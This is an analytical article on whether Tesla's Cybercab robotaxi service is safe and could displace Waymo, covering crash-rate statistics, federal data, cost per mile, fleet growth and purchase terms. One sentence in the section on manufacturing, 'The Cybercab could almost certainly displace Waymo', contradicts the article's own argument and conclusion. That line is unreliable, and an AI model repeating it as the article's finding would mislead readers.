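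A robotaxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes, because one crash can involve several vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles is just as good as those drivers, yet it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

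### What one smooth ride shows

At the human average of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, the risk of such a crash on a five-mile trip is 5 × 3.3 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1 in 60,000. If police hear of only 40 percent of crashes, the risk of any crash is about 1 in 24,000, which is still far too small for a passenger to notice.

A driver ten times as dangerous as the average would finish 99.98 percent of the same trips without a police-reported crash. A passenger would need about 18,000 crash-free trips in a row, or 25 years at two trips a day, to rule out a driver that bad with 95 percent confidence.

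A very safe car and a fairly dangerous one would both give mostly smooth rides, so Lowe's smooth ride in Austin, and those that Tesla owners posted about, are little evidence of which kind they rode in. A bad ride can be more informative. If a car runs a red light on one of a reviewer's first trips, it probably does so more often than once in a million miles.

### A million miles without a death

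When no events have been recorded, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could be. If an event happens at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no events would have been less than 5 percent.

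Tesla announced at the launch that it had driven one million unsupervised miles. TechRadar reported this as the total for the whole Robotaxi service, which is more plausible than the account that attributes the miles to Cybercabs alone, since Texas had only 45 Cybercabs registered.

If nobody died in those miles, which is consistent with the crash reports, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the death rate at 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the US rate in the first half of 2026 as 1.02 per 100 million miles. Tesla's million miles are therefore compatible with any death rate from nearly zero to almost 300 times the national one. At the national rate, the chance of driving a million miles without a death is about 99 percent.

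To show a lower death rate than the national one, a fleet would need about 294 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles). One death would raise that to about 465 million miles, and two deaths to about 617 million. The rate for the whole of 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the fleet would need 273 million miles without a death.

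These figures apply to a fleet much safer than human drivers. If the software were only 20 percent safer, the fleet would need to drive roughly 7 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing it. The national rate also includes rural highways and motorcycles, so a fair test would use a rate for city streets, which would change the required mileage.

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so they show sooner how safe the rides are. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its part of Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with no injury crashes could show that it was better than this in less than a million miles.

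### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, all with a safety monitor in the car. The crashes included a collision with a cyclist, an animal hit at 27 mph and a 6 mph collision while backing up. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026 in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* compared this rate with one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers and concluded that the robotaxis crashed four times as often.

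The "four times" figure is uncertain because the robotaxi count includes contacts that a human driver might never report. But the cars had monitors aboard who could step in, so the software might have done worse without them.

The fullest count of the latest federal data comes from a newsletter that is strongly critical of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025:

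| | Monitor aboard | No monitor aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with an injury | 2 | 1 |
| Injury crashes that led to hospital treatment | 1 | 1 |

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, and the first driverless crashes in the data are from May. Motorhead puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million through September, which gives about 12 crashes per million miles.

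That is less alarming when compared with Waymo's record. Motorhead also counts more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, or about 10 for every million of the 271 million miles that Waymo drove without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's own rate must be lower, because the reports include Zoox's and some from after June. But with only 24 crashes, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 18 per million, so this crude count doesn't clearly show a difference between the two companies.

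The injury figures are more favourable to Tesla. One injury crash in nearly 2 million driverless miles is about 0.5 per million, close to Waymo's 0.52 in Austin and well below the human benchmark of 3.25 for the streets Waymo uses there. But with only one event, the 95 percent range runs from almost zero to nearly 3 per million. The top of that range is just below the Austin benchmark but above the Phoenix one, and Tesla's miles come from several cities and perhaps from quieter streets. A second injury crash, or one that Tesla recorded as "unknown", would also change the result considerably. The data show at most that Tesla's driverless cars have not injured people at an obviously high rate.

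Motorhead argues that the record is getting worse, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But judging whether the crash rate rose requires the fleet's monthly mileage. If the fleet had driven about one million miles by the start of September and nearly two million by the end, it had 18 crashes in the first million and six in the second, so its crash rate fell sharply. If it had passed Tesla's one million figure much earlier, the rate may have risen.

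Tesla's supporters have drawn conclusions from small numbers too. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reported that the filing for mid-June to mid-July listed two incidents, and that in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. Nobody was hurt. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the fleet drove about 240,000 miles that month, its average for the year, ordinary human drivers would have had a 45 percent chance of driving the same distance without a police-reported crash of any kind.

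#### Crashes under remote control

A remote operator was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes, according to Motorhead. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. The federal reports provide some of the information Tesla withheld when it refused to tell Senator Markey about any crashes involving remote help. None of the Waymo and Zoox reports describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

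*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) adds that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision. This is true but uninformative, since the reports only cover crashes. If remote operators had also moved 5,000 cars without hitting anything, the data would include none of those takeovers.

The crashes show that Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving doesn't prevent collisions, though it should make them milder. Tesla also listed its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, and in two it did not record the remote operator in the field meant for the driver. Anyone who counts crashes from the form alone would blame the software for a human's mistake.

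#### The Cybercab's share

The federal data distinguish Cybercabs from Model Ys. Loynds reports eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, involved test cars with steering wheels, pedals and a human supervisor.

Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the four driverless crashes happened at about 5 mph (8 km/h) or less. They seem to be those Loynds describes as a pothole, a bump from another car in a parking lot, a rear-end collision in traffic, and a car that crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 mph. Other drivers apparently caused two of them. The sidewalk incident is harder to excuse and could have been serious if someone had been walking there.

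The two accounts conflict on injuries. Webtekno attributes both Cybercab injury crashes to faster tests with a driver aboard, but Loynds describes a minor injury that involved a hospital after a 5 mph crash in Austin. The injury field for a 53 mph crash with a passenger car is marked "unknown".

There is no way to turn the four driverless crashes into a rate, because Tesla has not published the Cybercab's mileage separately.

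#### What Tesla redacted

For a long time, outsiders could not read what had happened in Tesla's crashes. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted these details as confidential (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). Motorhead now relies on the descriptions of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, so those must be readable. Records on customers' cars still have gaps. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson (2026)) reports three more crashes in which Tesla had listed one of its driver-assistance systems as engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it.

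### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla's best-known safety claims are about supervised FSD in customers' cars. Its chief financial officer reportedly said a car using FSD was "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Musk showed a chart in which he claimed 85 percent fewer crashes. According to Motorhead, the company now advertises nine times fewer major collisions.

The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, makes four objections to the method:

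- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with US crashes in which a truck towed a vehicle away, a broader group that includes milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with all cars on US roads, which are much older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on at the time or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds.
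- It relied on data that the cars transmit automatically, and a crash that destroys the transmitter may never enter the count.

The first objection is the most damaging. If two groups of drivers are equally safe and airbags deploy in half of their towed cars, counting airbag crashes for one group and towed cars for the other would make the first group look twice as safe. Federal data on airbag crashes were available, so Tesla could have avoided the problem.

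The objection about time is less clear-cut. If FSD steers toward a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, Tesla's method leaves out a crash that FSD may have caused. But a driver can also make a new mistake within 30 seconds. The best solution would be to publish the results for both windows.

These objections show that any safety advantage supervised FSD has over ordinary driving is probably smaller than Tesla's figures suggest, but they don't show that supervised FSD is more dangerous. The more basic problem for the Cybercab is that a human supervised all those miles, so even a perfect version of Tesla's calculation wouldn't show how safely the software drives alone.

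### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have tried to deal with most of these problems. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through January 2025.

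They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and built the human benchmark from police reports and state mileage estimates. They matched the two by vehicle type, road type and location, then compared the rates of three types of crash: those with any injury, those with an airbag deployment and those with a suspected serious injury. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for all three.

The researchers also divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's biggest improvement over human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where it had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). It also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo was not significantly worse than humans in any of the 11 types.

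The comparison that Waymo updates on its website now covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, well above the round figure of 200 million in its August post.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

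The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 of these, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, a much smaller improvement than at intersections.

The human benchmark depends on several adjustments. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which raises the benchmark in dense cities such as San Francisco. But Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still only about a third of the human rate in Phoenix, which has the lowest benchmark of its five areas.

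Inflated mileage wouldn't explain the result either. Waymo supplies its own mileage figures, and NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report any. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to turn an average injury record into this one.

Some support comes from a method that doesn't need mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and humans, using reports from every company between 2021 and 2024. It describes its results on intersection and single-vehicle crashes as pointing in the same direction as those of Kusano and colleagues. However, the method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

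### What Waymo's figures leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate result. It also gives no separate result for deaths. At the national rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even zero deaths would fall just short of showing an improvement. The best available substitute is the combined category of serious injury or death, but that result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts.

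Some other differences could favour Waymo. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by a similar amount. Its cars are also newer than average. In response, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. The study found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers of recent models. The crash comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

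Waymo's own staff wrote the main studies. Peer review and public data make this less of a problem, because others can repeat the calculations, but reviewers don't normally check a company's mileage figures. The senators pointed out that NHTSA does not require independent verification of any company's safety statistics. Their letter cites a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper, whose headline says that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. That is still right about deaths, but it seems too sceptical about injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, given how strong the evidence now is.

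Cars with a low crash rate can also be dangerous in other ways. The letter refers to a shooting during which, according to officials, five Waymo cars blocked first responders. Someone could die because a car blocked an ambulance, and the crash statistics would not include the death. Crash statistics also leave out illegal passes of stopped school buses, the subject of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of Waymo, unless the car hits a child.

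### The federal investigations of Tesla

NHTSA is investigating dozens of incidents in which Teslas on supervised FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, as Condon reported in September. Some of the cars hit other vehicles and injured people. This investigation is separate from the one on poor visibility.

Dozens of incidents among millions of cars could still mean a low rate per mile, and the investigation concerns customers' cars, not the robotaxi service. It still matters for the Cybercab because passengers have no way to brake if FSD misses a red light, as a supervising driver could. If a Cybercab ran a light without hitting anything, NHTSA's crash data probably wouldn't include it.

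In another investigation, NHTSA is examining why Tesla apparently broke the rules by failing to report crashes promptly. Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were, so the September figure of six driverless crashes is provisional and could rise. Late reporting doesn't prove that Tesla hid crashes, since a company with millions of connected cars may have trouble processing every crash, but it weakens any safety claim that depends on a complete count.

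NHTSA is also considering a petition about the robotaxis specifically. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a member of the public alleged in September that Model Y robotaxis and Cybercabs exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. The agency lists no crashes or injuries and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the cars do speed there, the danger might not show up in crash counts for years.

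### What Tesla would have to publish

NHTSA says its reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency therefore collects crash reports without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage for download, by city and by small map area, along with a list that links each crash to the federal report. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, has said he hopes other companies will do the same.

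For a fair comparison, Tesla would need to publish:

- unsupervised miles by month, city and type of road, with Cybercabs and Model Ys separate
- miles with a monitor aboard, in the same form
- a full description of every crash, including injuries, airbags and whether a remote operator was driving
- the number of remote takeovers, including those that ended well
- events without a crash, such as running a red light or blocking an emergency vehicle

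The senators asked NHTSA to require all companies to disclose much of this, including mileage, road types and events without a crash. Monthly mileage seems unlikely to be much of a trade secret, since Waymo publishes its own by street area.

With these data, outsiders could apply Waymo's method to Tesla and compare both companies with human drivers in the same parts of Austin. If Tesla's cars injured people twice as often per mile as Waymo's, six or seven million unsupervised miles would give a 50% chance of detecting the difference. That is three to four times what Tesla had driven by the end of September, so outsiders would not have to wait for hundreds of millions of miles.

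## Could the Cybercab displace Waymo?

Tesla's robotaxi service is growing fast enough to become a serious rival to Waymo, but in early December 2026 Waymo was still well ahead in cars, cities and rides. That doesn't refute Lowe, who wrote only that Waymo's days "could be numbered". The forecast depends on whether Tesla can close the gap, and the case for it has four premises:

1. The Cybercab is much cheaper to build and run than Waymo's cars.
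2. Tesla can build far more of them.
3. Tesla can enter new cities faster.
4. Riders will choose the Cybercab.

### Fleets, cities and rides

Tesla has gained most quickly in Texas. At the end of May 2026 it had 42 vehicles on the state's register and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Tesla first overtook Waymo on 10 November. Waymo briefly regained the lead, but on 17 November Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and a Model Y in one batch, putting it ahead by 1,507 to 1,321. The November figures come from *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cautions that registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers.

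Several hundred of Tesla's registered cars were probably still waiting to enter service. Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered by 26 November, according to Hale. With the 734 Model Ys on the register, Tesla had about 1,840 cars registered in Texas alone. Yet Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines riders' sightings with public data, counted just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis nationwide, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla has presumably built others that it has not registered.

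| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in Texas, 28 May 2026 | 42 | 577 |
| Registered in Texas, 17 November 2026 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| US fleet without safety drivers, early September | Over 200 | Over 4,000 |
| Latest count of the US fleet | Over 1,300 (2 December) | About 4,000 (20 October) |
| Cities with driverless service | 8 (December) | 14 or 15 (September) |
| Paid rides a week | Not announced with its latest mileage | Over 500,000 (October) |

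Tesla's two national figures may not be comparable, since the September count left out supervised cars and the December count may include them. Waymo's number of cities depends on whether San José counts separately from San Francisco.

Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes by city, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown from Bloomberg. At the start of September, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin. It had at least 3,800 across all its cities.

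Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In filings with California's regulator, Waymo reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If its cars in other states were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 a week, but cars in cities where Waymo launched recently are probably less busy.

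Herger estimates a much higher four million rides a month, starting with 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. The Bay Area figure can't be right for the summer, because all of California averaged fewer than 1.3 million rides a month in July and August. It is more likely a statewide figure.

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. It didn't say how many rides this involved or whether the total included supervised driving. Its mileage counter was rising by about 230,000 miles a day, up from about 81,000 six weeks earlier, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina. If that's right, Tesla's whole fleet now drives nearly two-thirds as far each day as Waymo's cars did in California over the summer.

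Waymo's California rides averaged 4.25 miles, and its cars had a passenger aboard for about 52 percent of their miles. If the same figures held for Tesla, it would be giving nearly 200,000 rides a week. This rough estimate is probably too high, because Waymo's cars drove empty more often when its service was newer.

### Is the Cybercab cheaper to run?

Morgan Stanley analyst Andrew Percoco has argued that, all else being equal, the robotaxi company with the lowest costs would win the most market share. The Daily Upside's *Uber, Waymo and Tesla Speed Toward Driverless Future* reports his argument and the general expectation that the Cybercab will be cheaper to produce and deploy than a Model Y.

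The best public evidence of what the Cybercab costs to build is its retail price of $29,990. The actual cost could be lower, or higher if Tesla is selling the first cars at a loss.

To show how much a cheap car might help, this example compares a Cybercab with a hypothetical rival that costs $90,000 including its sensors, which is not Waymo's actual cost. Both cars last 300,000 miles and drive 170 miles a day. That daily distance is close to what the California filings and Bloomberg's fleet figures imply for Waymo, and Tesla's mileage counter implies a similar distance for its cars. The number of cars per remote worker comes from Waymo's February letter to Senator Markey, and the share of empty miles comes from California data. The other figures are assumptions.

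| Cost | Assumption | Cybercab | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $30,000 or $90,000 over 300,000 miles | 10¢ | 30¢ |
| Energy | The smaller car uses less | 3¢ | 5¢ |
| Cleaning and charging | $25 per car per day | 15¢ | 15¢ |
| Remote staff | $30 an hour, day and night, one person per 43 cars | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| Insurance, repairs and tires | Same for both | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| **Total per mile driven** | | **48¢** | **70¢** |
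| **Total per passenger mile** | 48 percent of miles are empty | **92¢** | **$1.35** |

In one example, a 4.25-mile ride costs about $3.90 in the Cybercab and about $5.70 in the rival. These figures exclude research, mapping, payment processing and the cost of starting service in a new city.

Nearly all of the Cybercab's cost advantage comes from its lower vehicle price. If the rival vehicle cost $50,000, that advantage would shrink from $1.80 a ride to about 70 cents.

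The Cybercab would lose its whole advantage if Tesla needed one remote worker for every 13 cars instead of every 43. Tesla has not disclosed its ratio. The advantage would also disappear if about 64 percent of the Cybercab's miles were empty, or if it drove only half as far each day, because the daily cost of cleaning and staff would be spread over half as many miles.

A cheap car helps Tesla only if the company can keep it busy with few people supporting it. Waymo has shown that keeping cars busy is difficult. In the third quarter, its cars drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have expanded its fleet faster than demand grew, been moving cars into new territory, or still been recovering from a pause in freeway driving.

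Waymo refused to tell Markey how often its remote staff help its cars, but the same filings give a partial answer. The staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so empty driving also creates work for them. If cars needed help several times per trip, the software and the staff would be sharing the driving, but the actual rate is far lower.

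Waymo is also introducing new vehicles. In August it opened the Ojai, an electric van made by the Chinese company Zeekr, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). By mid-November it had 447 Ojais and 874 of its older Jaguar I-Paces registered in Texas. Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo. Production on that scale should lower the cost of each car, though the cost would have to fall a long way to match the Cybercab's retail price.

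### Can Tesla build more cars?

The Cybercab could almost certainly displace Waymo. Waymo buys its vehicles from other manufacturers, while Tesla says its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At full capacity, the factory would need about 12 days to build as many cars as Waymo has in its fleet.

Tesla's factory could in theory build more than 340 Cybercabs a day, but the number registered in Texas rose by only 1,062 between 31 August and 26 November, an average of 12 a day. Tesla registers cars in batches and may have unregistered ones in storage, so it could be building well over 12 a day, but outsiders can't tell how many.

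Tesla plans a much larger robotaxi fleet. Besides giving the Cybertruck's factory space in Texas to the Cybercab, the company said in November that it would spend €3 billion expanding its factory near Berlin. According to IT之家, the new plant there could build up to one million Cybercabs a year after production begins in 2029. Condon reported that Musk also hopes eventually to turn hundreds of thousands of customers' cars into part-time taxis through a software update, which would add far more cars than the Cybercab has so far.

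Waymo can keep growing without matching these numbers. It wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf. In September, Waymo secured $5 billion in debt to pay for expansion. The 2026 target looks difficult, since Waymo had only about 4,000 cars in late October, with a little over two months left to double its fleet.

Factory capacity is also only one of the limits on a robotaxi company, which needs charging space, cleaners, remote staff and permission to operate. If NHTSA's audit forced Tesla to seek an exemption, the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year would erase most of its manufacturing advantage. The extra cars would also need passengers, and Waymo increased its driving in California over the summer without increasing its rides.

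Tesla can reply that a cheaper service would attract people who don't use taxis now. This is plausible, and the new riders could keep a large fleet of inexpensive cars from sitting idle. But this would require Tesla to pass its lower costs on to passengers.

### Can Tesla enter cities faster?

Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised Model Ys. By December 2026 it was offering rides without a human driver in eight cities. Tesla plans to make Miami the Cybercab's third city on 10 December. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Las Vegas and Arizona would come next, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026).

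Tesla's service areas are also growing quickly. It recently expanded the one in Austin by 56 percent, to 689 square miles, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). The new area includes the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Waymo's area in Austin was 150 square miles in September.

According to Kothari, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, and Tesla took about a year and a half. The comparison overstates Tesla's advantage, since Waymo spent much of that decade inventing the technology and had few cars. Waymo's next 10 million miles took only a year. Tesla's total may also include supervised miles, though Waymo's early testing had safety drivers too.

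The stronger objection is that all eight of Tesla's driverless cities are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states. Waymo operates in eight states, and more than half its cars are in California, where Tesla's taxis still have human supervisors because of state rules. Tesla's speed in Texas therefore doesn't show how fast it could take over Waymo's largest market.

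Waymo is expanding too. It opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public together at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It is testing in London and Tokyo and has announced plans for Canada, Singapore and Spain. Its latest California filing covers 18 counties, up from five, after the state approved a larger area, but the company said it would open the new territory gradually.

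Las Vegas and Arizona will be a better test of Tesla's claim than another Texas city. Phoenix is one of Waymo's largest markets, with more than 500 cars in a service area of 350 square miles. Tesla would compete there with a company that already has riders and enough cars to reach them quickly.

### Will riders choose it?

A passenger with both apps can compare fares and waits before booking, so neither company can rely much on loyalty. If Tesla were consistently cheaper and just as quick, many riders would presumably switch, though they could also switch back.

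There is little sign yet of a large discount. The rider whose Austin trip became a 70-minute detour paid $20, roughly the market rate, but that is only one fare, from September. A proper comparison would mean requesting the same trip from both companies at the same moment, at various times of day and in different neighbourhoods. It should also cover how long each trip takes, because a lower fare is poor value if the ride is much slower because the car avoids the highway.

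Waits depend on how many cars are near the passenger. Waymo had at least two cars per square mile in Austin in September. To match that across its new 689-square-mile area, Tesla would need about 1,380 cars in Austin alone, more than Robotaxi Tracker counted in its whole national fleet. Tesla can position its cars where most people want them, so a passenger downtown may not notice the lower density. Someone in an outer suburb will probably wait longer, but Waymo may not serve that suburb at all.

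#### Two seats

The Cybercab's two seats keep the car small and cheap. When Tesla sends a Model Y to a larger group, it loses that cost advantage on the trip. Tesla also has to keep both models near passengers, which is harder than managing a fleet of interchangeable cars.

Tesla plans to fill the gap with a Model Y that has no steering wheel or pedals, and with a larger vehicle called the Robovan. According to Kothari, Tesla's website lists the Robovan as "coming soon". Waymo already has vans in service. For now, the Cybercab can compete for only some of Waymo's trips, even in the cities where both operate.

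#### Public trust

Most Americans are wary of driverless cars. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, seven in ten US adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in one, 16 percent were "somewhat" comfortable, and 7 percent were "extremely" or "very" comfortable. Condon reported that Gallup found more people in 2025 than in 2018 considered all or mostly human-driven cars the safest option.

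Texans seem more open to the technology. In a June poll, they supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

These surveys don't predict ridership very well. A company can fill thousands of taxis even if most of the country refuses to use them, and Waymo gives half a million rides a week despite the same public doubts. Tens of thousands of people signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo opened there. Trust may grow as people ride, though a serious crash could reduce it.

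Musk's unpopularity is another problem for Tesla. Nearly six in ten adults had an unfavourable view of him in a January 2026 Pew poll. Some may avoid a Tesla taxi for that reason, but the poll didn't cover taxis, and a shorter wait or a lower fare could matter more to riders. A crash in any company's driverless car could hurt both Waymo and Tesla.

### Would Waymo have to lose?

Even if all four premises were true, Waymo would not necessarily go out of business. Tesla could overtake it in cars and rides while Waymo kept growing. The forecast also depends on the market having room for only one of them, or on low fares making Waymo's business unsustainable.

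The first possibility looks unlikely. Goldman Sachs estimated that the number of robotaxis on the road would rise from about 7,000 in 2025 to one million by 2030 and six million by 2035. If that is roughly right, Waymo's planned 20,000 cars would be a small part of the market, and several companies could expand at once.

The second is a more serious threat. If Tesla charged less than it cost Waymo to provide a ride, Waymo would have to lower its costs, lose money or limit itself to trips that the Cybercab can't serve. The difference in the cost example was $1.80 a ride, which is small beside the $20 fare from Austin but would matter a lot if competition brought fares down to $5 or $6. Waymo has a wealthy parent company, so it could probably withstand a price war for years.

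The evidence suggests that Tesla will take a substantial share of the market if its cars prove safe and it can operate them with few staff, but not yet that Waymo will disappear.

### The Cybercab for private buyers

Tesla opened Cybercab orders to selected customers on 13 November. The car costs $29,990 plus a mandatory subscription of $299 a month, with the first month included, and buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). The subscription covers autonomous driving, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacements.

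The purchase and subscription cost about $65,600 over ten years, as Potter calculated in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. Owners must also buy their own insurance, even though Tesla's software drives the car. Musk has said the monthly fee is too high, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*.

Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, describes unusually strict terms in the purchase agreements:

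- Owners can't sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. Those who do face a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely.
- They generally can't lend it to anyone unless they ride along, though Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app.
- They need Tesla's authorization to earn money from ride-hailing or deliveries.
- The car works only in areas that Tesla has approved, and Tesla can change the boundaries.

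The approved areas are in the same eight cities as the Robotaxi service. Tesla supports both Austin and Houston, but an owner in Austin can't take the car to Houston unless Tesla connects the two service areas. If Tesla shrank an area, an owner near the edge could have a car that can't drive them home.

Tesla had apparently not begun delivering Cybercabs by 3 December. Musk told shareholders that day that the company would sell "a few" that month and make them more widely available in 2027, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. Tesla still had to finish software that would let an individual use the car and not "have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". Musk expected the software within a week or two.

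In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) argued in October that customers would receive a car they couldn't drive and that couldn't drive itself. Under the terms published in November, the car is supposed to drive itself inside the service areas, which partly answers the criticism. But Musk's statement confirms that the software for owners wasn't ready when Tesla started taking non-refundable deposits. If Tesla delivers the software before the cars, the car won't be useless, but it will still be much less useful than an ordinary one.

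Selling Cybercabs to private customers is unlikely to affect Waymo soon. By October Tesla was putting every Cybercab it built into its own taxi fleet, and Musk said it would keep most of them. Hogan, in *'End Of The Year'*, describes the first private customers as more or less beta testers. Tesla hopes to let customers' Model Ys join the Robotaxi service in the second quarter of 2027, but the Cybercab purchase agreement lets Tesla decide whether an owner's Cybercab can join. If Tesla admits owners' cars in large numbers, it could expand its fleet with the owners' money, but it would have to share the fares and make sure the cars are cleaned.

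### Uber and human drivers

Lowe also wrote that the Cybercab "poses questions" to Uber. It does, because passengers order a Cybercab through Tesla's own app, so Uber earns nothing from the ride. Uber helps human drivers find passengers, but a company with its own cars and a popular app doesn't need that help.

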